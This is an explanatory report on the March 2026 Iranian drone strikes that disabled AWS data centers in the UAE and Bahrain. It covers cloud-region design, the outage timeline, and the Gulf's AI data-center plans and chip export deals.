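# Iranian strikes on Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, 2026

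## How a cloud region works and how the war reached the Gulf

On 1 and 2 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone struck close enough to an AWS site in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes were the first known military attack to disable sites of a major American cloud company. On 15 September AWS announced it could not restore data that existed only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE "availability zones".

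Cloud companies expect to lose a building occasionally, and they arrange their sites so that customers barely notice. In Bahrain the damage reached several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", AWS (2026) wrote in the dated notices on its public Health Dashboard, here called the AWS status log. Well before the war, AWS had published in some detail what those services could withstand.

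### Data centers, zones and regions

A data center is a building full of servers, together with the power supply, cooling and network lines that keep them running. A cloud company rents out its servers, so a bank or a ministry can run software without owning the machines. *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries* (AWS, 2024), a white paper, describes the two levels at which AWS groups its data centers. An availability zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. Zones share no generators or cooling equipment. A region is a group of at least three zones in one part of the world, and AWS runs each region separately, with a few exceptions.

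Customers choose which region to use. Their data stays only in that region unless they copy it elsewhere themselves or turn on a feature that copies it.

AWS builds the zones of a region far enough apart that a single fire or flood is less likely to hit more than one, but close enough to keep identical copies of fast-changing data. The usual method, synchronous copying, confirms each change only after a second site has stored it too, so every change waits for a signal to travel there and back. Light covers roughly 200 km per millisecond in glass fiber, so a second site 100 km away adds about one millisecond, while one 2,000 km away adds about twenty. Adding twenty milliseconds to each change would seriously slow a payment system that makes dozens of changes per purchase. AWS keeps the zones within about 100 km of each other, with delays under 10 milliseconds.

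The white paper also lists the events that should never take out two zones at once: failures of utility power, water or fiber lines, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. The list does not include armed attack. This matters because the design depends on zones failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each zone has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destruction in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance that a region loses two of its three zones is about 3 in a million. If an enemy targets several zones, the causes are no longer independent. The chance of losing two then depends mostly on whether the attack comes and how well the air defenses work, and 100 km of spacing gives little protection against drones that have already crossed the Gulf.

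### What fails when a zone fails

Some AWS services are zonal, which means the customer places each resource in a single zone. The main examples are EC2, which rents out virtual servers, and EBS, which provides the disks attached to them. A virtual server behaves like a separate computer but is a share of a physical machine, so it stops when that machine loses power. Customers can protect a disk by taking snapshots, which are saved copies they can use to create a new disk in another zone. Without a snapshot or other copy, the data depends on one zone's hardware.

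Other services are regional. AWS spreads their data and workload over several zones and gives the customer a single address, so the customer doesn't have to think about zones. S3, which stores files of any kind, and DynamoDB, a database service, both work this way. AWS designed S3 to keep its data intact and available after the total loss of one zone, but not two, and in the UAE two zones went down in less than a day. Many other AWS services depend on S3 and DynamoDB, so problems in these two spread to others.

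The difference between zonal and regional services helps explain the September announcement. In the UAE, AWS gave up on recovering what customers had kept in only one zone but kept trying to recover regional resources. In Bahrain, it gave up on recovering everything that had no copy outside the region, including S3 files.

The control plane is the software that creates, changes and moves cloud resources. When a customer orders a virtual server, the control plane finds a physical machine with room, assigns network connections, prepares a disk and applies security rules. The data plane does the work the customer wants, such as running the server and storing and returning data. AWS keeps the two separate because control planes are more complicated and fail more often. A server that is already running does not need the control plane, so it should keep running if the control plane fails. AWS calls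 this static stability.

Spare servers that are already running are therefore more useful in an emergency than a plan to order new ones, which depends on a working control plane and on free machines when many other customers want them too. On 1 March AWS warned of longer waits for new servers in the undamaged UAE zones. The white paper illustrates the cost of running spares with an application that needs six servers. If the customer runs three in each of three zones, six remain when one zone fails, but the customer pays for nine, 50% more than the application needs. If the example is extended to two failed zones, three servers remain, half of what the application needs. Covering that case would take six servers in every zone, eighteen in all, or three times what the application needs. Few customers would have paid for that based on AWS's list of hazards.

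Failover means switching an application from failed equipment to a working copy elsewhere. It can be quick between zones, because synchronous copying keeps the data the same in both, but it is much harder between regions. When AWS issued the white paper, it offered no synchronous copying between regions, so a customer who switched could find the latest changes missing and had to reconcile the two sets of records or accept the loss. All the parts of an application that depend on one another also have to move together, and engineers need to rehearse the move regularly to know that it works. A customer could build a synchronous database across two distant regions, but it would be slow, and an outage in either region could stop it.

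Given those costs, AWS advised that "most customers can achieve their resilience goals in a single Region". This advice seems sound for fires and floods, but a customer who followed it and kept no backup abroad had no protection against the loss of a region.

### The two Gulf regions

AWS opened its Bahrain region, ME-SOUTH-1, at the end of July 2019. It was the company's first region in the Middle East and its 22nd worldwide, and it had three zones, according to the launch notice from AWS (2019). In a longer press release, AWS (2019) promised that the zones would be far enough apart to "significantly reduce the risk of a single event impacting business continuity".

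Bahrain's government planned early to close its own data centers and rely on Amazon's. The head of its Information & eGovernment Authority expected 30% of the country's 72 government entities to have moved to AWS by the end of 2019, and most government data centers to have shut by June 2020. The finance ministry's revenue bureau already ran its value-added tax system on AWS. Private customers in the Middle East included the ride-hailing company Careem, the bank Emirates NBD and Bahrain's stock exchange. These forecasts and endorsements come from an AWS press release and do not establish how much of the Bahraini government depended on the Bahrain cloud region by 2026.

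The UAE region, ME-CENTRAL-1, followed in August 2022, also with three zones. AWS said it planned to spend $5 billion in the country through 2036 on construction, running costs and local purchases. In its launch release, AWS promoted the region as a way to meet data residency requirements, which are legal or contractual duties to keep certain data inside a given country. Before the launch, a UAE customer with such a duty could not meet it in an AWS region, since the nearest one was in Bahrain. The school operator GEMS Education and the education-technology company Alef Education both welcomed the launch for this reason. The UAE health ministry planned to connect all of the country's public and private care providers through its work with AWS. The residency duties that gave customers a strong reason to use the new region often also limited their freedom to keep a second copy of their data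 abroad.

Three zones is the minimum for an AWS region. In both countries, then, the loss of two would leave only one.

Missiles and drones were a known danger in the Gulf when AWS built there. The Congressional Research Service's *The Arab Gulf States, the Iran Conflict, and U.S. Relations* (2026) cites the 2019 attacks on Saudi energy sites, attributed to Iran and Iran-backed groups, and the 2022 attacks on the UAE by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen. AWS opened its two Gulf regions in those same years. In June 2025, after US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, Iran itself made a limited attack on Qatar.

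### The war begins

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a series of strikes on Iran. Their stated aims were to bring about regime change and to hit Iran's nuclear and ballistic missile programs (House of Commons Library, *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026*, 2026). Indirect talks on a new nuclear agreement had failed that month. The Omani foreign minister, who mediated, had reported significant progress, but President Trump said he was "not thrilled" with the talks.

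Iran announced that it would target Israel and US bases across the region, but it also fired on other military and civilian locations in Arab states, many of which host American forces. Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, and US forces use Al Dhafra Air Base in Abu Dhabi. Immediately after the first US and Israeli strikes, Iran fired on all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Oman, Kuwait and Bahrain. It did so even though, according to the Congressional Research Service, Gulf governments had reportedly argued against the use of force in January and some had reportedly refused the United States their airspace for offensive operations. The UAE took nearly half of all Iranian attacks on the six states up to mid-May, by which time a ceasefire of 8 April had reduced the fighting without ending it. The House of Commons Library's *Iran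 in 2026* (2026) reports that armed conflict later resumed.

The best figures for the first days come from the UAE Ministry of Defence, which published running totals. The Abu Dhabi news outlet Aletihad reported the first total in *UAE air defences intercept 137 missiles, 209 drones* (2026) and the total for the following afternoon in *UAE air defences intercept 165 ballistic, two cruise missiles, 541 drones* (2026). The table adds the totals for the next two days. The figure of 44 for 2 March is the number of drones the ministry detected minus the number it shot down.

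| Statement published | Ballistic missiles detected | Drones detected | Drones shot down | Drones not shot down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 02:20 | 137 | 209 | 195 | 14 |
| 1 March, 17:24 | 165 | 541 | 506 | 35 |
| 2 March, 19:58 | 174 | 689 | 645 | 44 |
| 3 March, 19:05 | 186 | 812 | 755 | 57 |

Binnie (2026) reported in *Iran conflict 2026*, for the defense publisher Janes, that the total, including eight cruise missiles, had passed 1,000 weapons by 3 March. Most of the ballistic missiles came in the first day. After that the attack consisted largely of one-way attack drones, which are uncrewed aircraft that explode on their target. Most of the weapons that got through were drones. Of the 186 ballistic missiles, 13 fell into the sea and one landed on UAE territory. The defenders stopped about 93% of the drones, a rate that barely changed over the four days. They did not stop the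 other 57, although at least some of the first 14 of these may have fallen into the sea. By 3 March the attacks had killed three people in the UAE and injured 68.

These numbers come from a party to the war, and the daily claims look slightly higher than the running totals support. For 2 March the ministry claimed 148 drones intercepted, in Aletihad's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), but its running total of drones shot down rose by only 139 from the previous statement. For 3 March it claimed 123, in Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 12 ballistic missiles,123 drones* (2026), but the total rose by 110. Both daily claims match the rise in drones detected. The running totals, in which the ministry admits some failures, are the safer guide.

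The ministry counted 21 drones that struck civilian targets in the UAE on the morning of 1 March. The first AWS site was probably not among those targets, because AWS said the site was hit at about 4:30 p.m. local time.

Bahrain, which is much smaller than the UAE, published less. Its defense force reported shooting down 45 missiles and nine drones by the early hours of 1 March, according to Aletihad's *Bahraini Air Systems successfully intercept 45 Iranian missiles, 9 drones* (2026). By the evening of 3 March the totals had reached 74 missiles and 92 drones, according to Emirates 24/7's *Bahrain destroys 74 missiles, 92 Iranian drones since Saturday* (2026). The shift toward drones was even sharper than in the UAE. The Bahraini figures cover only what the defenders destroyed, so they don't show how many drones reached the ground. In a statement carried by The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Defense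 Forces Successfully Intercept Iranian Missile and Drone Attacks* (2026), the force acknowledged damage to civilian property and "critical infrastructure" but did not name the sites.

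## The Gulf's plan to become an AI computing center, 2025 to February 2026

The AWS sites that Iranian drones hit belonged to general-purpose cloud regions. Gulf governments and American companies had already agreed to build far larger data centers for AI. They reached many of these agreements in May 2025, when President Trump toured the region with technology executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Andy Jassy of Amazon. The largest of the new sites was months from its planned opening when the war began.

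### Why AI companies looked to the Gulf

Training and running a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialized chips, which use a great deal of electricity. The term "AI compute" covers the chips, power and buildings together. In the United States, power had become hard to get. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that data centers in Virginia had to wait four to seven years for a grid connection. New high-voltage lines could take a decade or more to approve. She cited an estimate that training a single leading model would need 5 gigawatts by 2030, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

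The UAE and Saudi Arabia had cheap energy and rulers who could overrule planning objections. According to Egan, the Saudi monarch could change an inconvenient law within weeks. The UAE also built nuclear reactors faster than the United States, averaging 8 years and 9 months compared with 10 years and 5 months, not counting time spent on permits. The difference was only 20 months, so quick permits probably mattered more to AI companies than quick construction.

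The UAE and Saudi Arabia had money to invest and wanted an industry to follow oil. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, was involved in most of the country's decisions. He led its AI policy, chaired its main AI company, G42, and reportedly controlled $1.5 trillion in sovereign wealth. Saudi Arabia announced a $100 billion AI program in 2024. Mayank Maheshwari, an equity analyst at Morgan Stanley, told Tom's Hardware, in *The Middle East had everything* (2026), that the region had been a "prime candidate" for data centers before the war. He cited its power, capital, government support and close political ties to the United States.

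The Gulf also lies between Europe, Asia and Africa. Nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 km of the UAE, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A signal in glass fiber covers that distance in about 16 milliseconds, fast enough for almost all uses of an AI model. Distance matters much less for training, which companies can do wherever they find enough power.

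### The Abu Dhabi AI campus

On 15 May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt data-center campus covering 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, American companies would run the data centers, and nuclear, solar and gas plants would supply the power. The campus would have about 30 times the combined capacity of three data centers, totaling 160 megawatts, that G42 and Microsoft had earlier planned in the UAE.

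Work began on a first gigawatt. A week later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project and its first large data-center project abroad. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* said the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026. Stargate UAE is a fifth of the campus, though press accounts sometimes use the name for the whole site. According to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*, G42 would build the project, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, Nvidia would supply the chips and Cisco the networking, and the Japanese investor SoftBank was also a backer. A promotional page, UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, later narrowed the opening date to the third quarter of 2026 and put the full gigawatt about three years away.

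The partners did not disclose a cost. Similar projects in the United States ran well over $10 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Officials presented OpenAI as the campus's first tenant. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026, carried by MSN) reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September 2026.

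In return, Washington asked for investment in the United States. Egan reported that G42 was to build an equivalent facility there for every one it built in the UAE. The Emirati investment company MGX had also become a founding partner in the original Stargate, OpenAI's American data-center program.

### Saudi Arabia, Amazon and Microsoft

Saudi Arabia signed separate deals with many companies instead of one large deal. Its sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, just before Trump arrived in Riyadh, and Humain quickly made deals with the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD for 500 megawatts of computing capacity each. The first Nvidia order was for 18,000 GB300s, then among its most advanced chips, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain*. By early 2026 the planned supply had grown to as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to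 the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Google joined a $10 billion partnership with Humain, and Elon Musk's company xAI planned a 500-megawatt data center in the kingdom, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. Humain aimed for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, according to Soliman (2026), *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, and its chief executive spoke of 6.6 gigawatts by 2034.

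Amazon had two Saudi plans of similar size, which accounts often confuse. It committed about $5.3 billion to an ordinary AWS cloud region, which it planned to open in 2026. Amazon and Humain also planned to invest more than $5 billion together in an "AI Zone," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Digital Infrastructure is Now a Strategic Asset in Modern Conflict*. Both plans were in addition to AWS's earlier $5 billion plan for the UAE.

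In November 2025, Microsoft said its UAE program would total $15.2 billion from 2023 through 2029. It expected to have spent $7.3 billion of this by the end of 2025, including $4.6 billion on data centers and $1.5 billion on a stake in G42. Of the remaining $7.9 billion, $5.5 billion was for more AI and cloud infrastructure.

Most of the other large figures were promises, and in February 2026 the Gulf had far more AI capacity planned than in operation. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had together committed about $2.5 trillion to US-linked technology investments by early 2026, according to CSIS. The research firm Gartner forecast that spending on data centers across the Middle East would reach $9.5 billion in 2025, up nearly 70% in a year, as Liu and Eadicicco report in *Trump helped build the Middle East's AI ambitions*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers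 many years and includes much besides data centers in the Gulf.

### The chip approvals

These plans all depended on American chips. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to its adversaries since 2022, and it required licenses for the Gulf because it feared that chips sold there would end up in China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration also capped exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped the caps. Under its May agreement, the UAE could reportedly import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through 2027. G42 would get 20%, or 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to American companies building data centers in the country.

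Companies still needed export licenses to ship chips. Microsoft had used licenses from the Biden years to bring in the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip used here as a unit of computing power. In September 2025 it won approval for the equivalent of 60,400 more. These would be GB300s, which are much more powerful, so the actual number of chips was lower.

The larger change of policy came on 19 November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) gives the date. Washington had previously opposed direct sales to state-backed AI companies in the Gulf, according to The American Bazaar, which valued 35,000 chips at about $1 billion.

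The approval was small compared with the plans, covering about a third of one year's allotment for G42. IEEE ComSoc estimates that 1 gigawatt can run roughly a million top-end chips, or about 1 kilowatt per chip. If GB300s need twice that, 35,000 of them would draw about 70 megawatts, a third of Stargate UAE's first phase. The Abu Dhabi campus therefore depended on many more US approvals, which Washington could withhold if it disliked how the Gulf companies used the chips.

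In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce required both buyers to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them. The Middle East Institute's January 2026 policy memo, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*, supported the exports and urged the department to publish the conditions. It described the rivalry with China as a "compute marathon" that the United States could win only by building abroad as well as at home.

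### The dangers people weighed

American critics and supporters of the Gulf projects argued mostly about China. In her report, Egan favored the projects but took the risks seriously. Smugglers had moved an estimated 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. G42 had promised to give up its Chinese holdings to get its deal with Microsoft, but the holdings reportedly went to another fund under Sheikh Tahnoon's control. Saudi Arabia had made no such promise and used the Chinese company Huawei as its main supplier of 5G equipment. A Chinese customer might also rent the chips over the internet, so Egan wanted operators to check who their customers were.

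Theft of AI models was another worry. Data centers that run advanced models hold the models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Egan called for strong cybersecurity and physical security to protect the AI companies' intellectual property. Microsoft and G42 had already signed an agreement, drafted in consultation with both governments, that covered physical security, cybersecurity, export controls and customer checks.

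Egan's third concern was that if the UAE one day had more AI compute than the United States, it might no longer need American partners, and Washington would have helped an undemocratic state reach that position. She proposed keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies and allowing the Gulf a lower level of compute under safeguards. Some objected that strict conditions would drive the Gulf states to Chinese suppliers. She thought this unlikely in the near term because Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand even at home.

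Egan's report came out in July 2025, a month after Iran's attack on Qatar. Its sections on the UAE and Saudi Arabia do not mention missiles or drones. Egan described Australia's remote sites as "safe from most physical threats", but she did not compare their safety with that of sites in the Gulf.

In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi oil facilities, including the processing plant at Abqaiq. Marks writes in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that the attack knocked out 5.7 million barrels a day of production in one morning, and that Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, recovered because it had spare capacity and reserves. The Houthis attacked Abu Dhabi in 2022, three years before Trump unveiled the campus there. Investors could have read these attacks as a sign that Gulf infrastructure was exposed, or that it could withstand an attack and keep working.

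The pre-war warning closest to what happened came from Sam Winter-Levy and Christopher Chivvis, who argued in the Washington Post that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical AI data centers. According to Marks, Winter-Levy had also cautioned repeatedly against concentrating American computing power in the Gulf.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gave a more general warning. It predicted that states would sabotage one another's AI projects to stop any rival from pulling ahead. The methods it listed ranged from espionage and cyberattacks to "kinetic strikes" on data centers, though Kutuzov notes that it described such strikes as unlikely. The paper was about competition between AI powers. Iran was not part of that competition, and it struck cloud sites owned by a company from a country it was fighting.

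CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, published in March 2026 after the war had begun, also warned that Iran and its allies could target data centers as they had targeted pipelines and refineries.

The companies' precautions followed the same priorities as the policy debate. Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Liu and Eadicicco that protection had "largely focused on preventing cyberattacks". Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge* that AWS had guards, fences, cameras and alarms at its data centers, which could keep out intruders but not stop a missile. The companies left defense against air attack to the host governments, which had built up their air defenses over decades with American help.

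Gulf governments may also have expected their investment in American-led projects to protect them. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that favors military restraint, argues that they did, and that they did not fully prepare for Iran to treat those projects as American targets. The magazine made this argument after the strikes, and it is hard to know what the governments privately expected. Washington wanted American companies to run the data centers because that made it harder for chips to reach China, but it also made it easier for Iran to identify the buildings with the United States.

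## The strikes of 1 and 2 March and how the outage spread

The AWS status log is the fullest record of the first three days. From 1 to 3 March, AWS posted 22 notices about the UAE region and 12 about Bahrain. The notices use US Pacific time, which was 12 hours behind the UAE and 11 behind Bahrain. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduce the UAE and Bahrain notices, respectively, with times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Their times match the log's, but these two monitoring sites are unreliable on how the outage ended. Pingoru lists the Bahrain outage as resolved on 21 April, but AWS still described that region as unavailable on 30 April.

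AWS gives each availability zone a code. The UAE zones are mec1-az1, mec1-az2 and mec1-az3, or UAE zones 1, 2 and 3 for short. The Bahrain zone that failed in March was mes1-az2, or Bahrain zone 2.

| UTC | Local time | Event, according to the AWS log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, about 12:30 | 16:30, UAE | "Objects" strike a data center in UAE zone 2 |
| 1 March, 12:51 | 16:51, UAE | First notice of trouble in the UAE region |
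| 1 March, 17:41 | 21:41, UAE | AWS describes the objects, the fire and the loss of power |
| 2 March, 02:01 | 06:01, UAE | Customers can again move network addresses out of UAE zone 2 |
| 2 March, 05:56 | 08:56, Bahrain | First notice of trouble in Bahrain zone 2 |
| 2 March, 05:59 | 09:59, UAE | First notice of new trouble in the UAE |
| 2 March, 06:46 | 10:46, UAE | AWS names UAE zone 3; nobody can start new servers in the region |
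| 2 March, 10:53 | 14:53, UAE | AWS reports high failure rates in S3 and a disrupted management console |
| 3 March, 00:19 | 04:19, UAE | AWS confirms that drones caused the damage |
| 3 March, 09:04 | 13:04, UAE | The console works again; S3 is improving |
| 3 March, 16:14 | 20:14, UAE | AWS stops posting detailed public notices on the UAE |

### The times of the strikes

AWS put the first strike at "around 4:30 AM PST" on Sunday 1 March, which is 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. Some accounts place it before dawn instead. Morocco World News' *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* cites AWS as saying the incidents happened early on Sunday morning. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, says Shaheds, a common type of Iranian one-way attack drone, hit both UAE sites before sunrise that day and debris damaged the Bahrain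 site the same morning.

The 4:30 a.m. time probably comes from a failure to convert from Pacific time. The UAE is exactly 12 hours ahead, so the unconverted time still looks plausible. Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* gives the converted time, 4:30 p.m., and Techzine's *Attacks in the Middle East affect AWS infrastructure (update)* also puts the first incident on Sunday afternoon.

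A running incident report from Snowflake, a company whose data-analysis service runs partly on AWS, supports an afternoon strike. Snowflake's *AWS* (2026) puts the start of the company's UAE problems at 12:25 UTC, or 4:25 p.m. local time. If the drone had hit before sunrise, both companies would have taken most of the day to notice the fire.

In a later notice in the log, AWS said that UAE zone 2 lost power at "approximately 4:00 AM PST", half an hour before the time it had given for the strike. But firefighters cut the power because of the fire, so the strike must have come first. Snowflake's time falls between the two, and the drone probably hit between 4:00 and 4:30 p.m. UAE time.

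AWS gave no strike times for the other two sites, only the times it noticed trouble. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* dates all three strikes to 1 March, and *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, from the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, calls them simultaneous. AWS's notices suggest a later date for the second UAE site. At 9:41 p.m. on 1 March, AWS described the region's other zones as functioning normally. At 6:01 the next morning, it was still telling customers to move network addresses to "the unaffected zones", in the plural. It first mentioned new trouble at 9:59 a.m., about 17 hours after the first strike. If the second strike disrupted service as quickly as the first, it came between roughly 6 and 10 a.m. on 2 March. But the log doesn't rule out an earlier drone strike whose damage took hours to bring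 the zone down.

The time of the strike in Bahrain is harder to establish. AWS posted its first notice about Bahrain at 8:56 a.m. local time on 2 March, and no earlier notice gives a time when the zone was still working normally. The Stack, a technology news site, also dates the loss of the zone to that day. AWS posted the Bahrain notice three minutes before its notice of new trouble in the UAE, which might mean that Iran struck both countries in one coordinated wave. The timing might also be chance, because the delay between a strike and a notice varies; for the first strike, it was about 20 minutes.

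### What hit the buildings

AWS took about 36 hours to attribute the incident to the war. On 1 March it said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire". When Reuters asked whether the incident was connected to the Iranian strikes, AWS did not confirm or deny it, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. On 2 March AWS was still referring reporters to its dashboard. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* is an example of journalists linking the fires to the strikes before AWS did.

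At 00:19 UTC on 3 March, AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two UAE facilities and that a drone strike close to a Bahrain facility had damaged it. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) noted that this was the first time AWS had said so. Fortune (2026) and The Stack give different days for the statement because it was still Monday in the United States and already Tuesday in London. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) later claimed the attacks.

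AWS has not published the type of drone, the number that hit each site or how it identified them. The UAE defense ministry's figures fit AWS's account better than 404 Media's headline. Up to 3 March, the ministry counted only one ballistic missile that landed on UAE territory, so missiles could not have caused both direct hits.

Judging by the same figures, the second hit seems unlikely to have been an accident. The ministry's count of drones detected but not shot down rose by nine between its statements on the afternoon of 1 March and the evening of 2 March. If the second strike fell in that period, at least one of about nine drones hit an AWS data center. This inference depends on the ministry's count and on AWS's statement that the hit was direct, because debris from a drone that defenders shot down could also start a fire.

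In a review dated 3 March, SynMax (2026), a firm that monitors energy sites from space, compared satellite images of four locations and found visible roof damage at one AWS data center in the UAE. It wrote that the building was "certainly not 'scorched to the ground'" but warned that its images could miss smaller damage. An image of a roof cannot show whether the power is on or whether water has reached the servers, which determined how long the AWS sites stayed down. SynMax's claim that visual confirmation is the most reliable way to judge how long a site will be out of operation is therefore doubtful for data centers.

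### From a fire to a failed zone

While fighting the fire in UAE zone 2, the fire department shut off both the public power supply and the generators that normally keep a data center running when that supply fails. At 9:41 p.m., about five hours after the strike, AWS was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on.

AWS reported only one direct hit in each UAE zone and has not said how many buildings each zone had. Either the zones were small, or their buildings depended on one another enough for one hit to impair the whole zone.

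AWS's software then redirected requests for regional services from zone 2 to the other two zones, largely as planned. AWS had moved the traffic of most services by 6:09 p.m., and most were recovering an hour later. S3, the file-storage service, kept running normally. Virtual servers and disks in zone 2 stayed down, and AWS told customers to rebuild them elsewhere from backups.

Many customers who tried to do so ran into a fault in the control plane, the software that creates and changes cloud resources. The problem concerned network addresses. A customer's website or application usually has a fixed public address on the internet, which AWS calls an Elastic IP address. To switch to a standby server in another zone without users noticing, the customer detaches the address from the dead server and attaches it to the working one. Each step is a request to the control plane, and by the evening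 of 1 March several kinds of request were failing:

- Requests for a new address hit limits that AWS had placed on their number.
- Requests to attach an address to a server returned errors.
- Requests to detach an address from a server in the dead zone did not work at all.
- Requests to list network connections failed unless the customer named the exact connection or server, probably because a full list would have to include equipment that could no longer answer.

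A customer could therefore have a healthy standby server in zone 1 or 3 and be unable to direct users to it, because the old address could not be detached from a machine without power. AWS repaired these functions one at a time. New addresses were becoming available again by 2:28 a.m. on 2 March, and attaching them was mostly working two hours later. At 6:01 a.m., 13 and a half hours after the strike, AWS announced that customers could detach addresses from the failed zone. Less than four hours later it reported new problems, which turned out to be the loss of zone 3.

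During that first evening AWS wrote that customers who ran their applications "redundantly across the AZs are not impacted by this event". This was too confident, because AWS had already acknowledged errors in networking requests, and customers who needed those requests to switch to another zone were affected. Customers who already had enough servers running in each zone, behind a system that shared traffic among them, were much better off. Snowflake warned throughout that its users in the UAE might be unable to sign in or run queries, even while only one zone was down. It did not say how it had spread its systems across zones, so its trouble doesn't show that full redundancy failed.

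### The loss of the second zone

The failure of UAE zone 3 turned a local outage into a regional one. AWS had built S3 to survive the loss of one zone, but with two down, customers saw "high failure rates" when storing and retrieving data. Many DynamoDB requests also failed.

AWS did not explain the DynamoDB failure in detail, but databases that keep three copies of their data commonly accept a change only when two of the three copies confirm it. They can still accept changes with one copy missing. When two are missing, there is no way to check from the last copy whether the others recorded a newer change before they became unreachable. Accepting changes on that copy alone could leave a bank balance or a stock count with two different values. Such a database stops accepting changes to avoid this, so it can be unavailable even when a working machine still holds an intact copy of the data.

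The failure also reached zone 1, which no drone had hit. According to AWS, servers already running there should have kept running, but at 10:46 a.m. on 2 March it reported that customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region. Starting a server depends on other services that were failing, and the remaining zone had limited capacity. When AWS allowed some launches again, it capped them and said it would relax the cap only when its basic services had recovered and it had enough capacity.

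Customers also lost much of their control over the resources they still had. AWS confirmed at 2:53 p.m. that the loss of two zones had disrupted both the AWS Management Console, the website where customers manage their resources, and the command line interface, which lets them do the same with typed commands. By then AWS was advising customers to switch to other regions, which most would do with one of these tools.

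The services built on S3 and DynamoDB failed next. They included Lambda, which runs short programs on demand; Kinesis, which handles continuous streams of data; and RDS, which runs conventional databases for customers. CloudWatch, which customers use to monitor their systems, also failed, so some could not easily see what was broken. AWS wrote on 3 March that these services would recover only as S3 and DynamoDB did. 404 Media reported around 60 affected services on 2 March, and the list in the AWS log eventually reached about 140 for the UAE. The list includes Bedrock, through which customers use AI models, as well as AWS Backup and AWS Elastic Disaster Recovery, which customers buy for emergencies.

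The outage had little effect beyond the Gulf. The log lists milder problems with a few of AWS's worldwide networking services, and AWS reported delays in sending DNS changes to its equipment in Bahrain.

Bahrain lost one zone in March, while the UAE lost two. AWS could not quickly repair the physical damage in either country, but the Bahrain region remained usable with its two working zones. AWS moved traffic away from Bahrain zone 2, as it had done in the UAE, and some requests to the control plane failed there as well. By 5:23 p.m. on 2 March, eight and a half hours after the first notice, it had restored the server and networking functions for the other two zones. Customers could start replacement servers there, and that evening AWS explained how to move addresses out of the damaged zone by adding one option to the command. The damaged zone still had no power on 3 March.

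### Why three zones were not enough

To see how far an attack changes the odds of a regional outage, suppose a region has three zones and works as long as any two of them do. Each zone has a 1% chance of failing in a given period, independently of the others. There are three possible pairs of zones, so the chance that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99. The chance that all three fail is 0.01³. The region's total chance of failing is therefore about 0.03%, or one in 3,400.

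Now suppose an attack has a 30% chance of disabling each zone. The same formula gives a 21.6% chance that the region fails (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). The risk to each zone has risen 30-fold, and the risk to the region more than 700-fold. The region fails only when at least two zones fail, so when the risks are small, the region's risk grows roughly with the square of each zone's risk.

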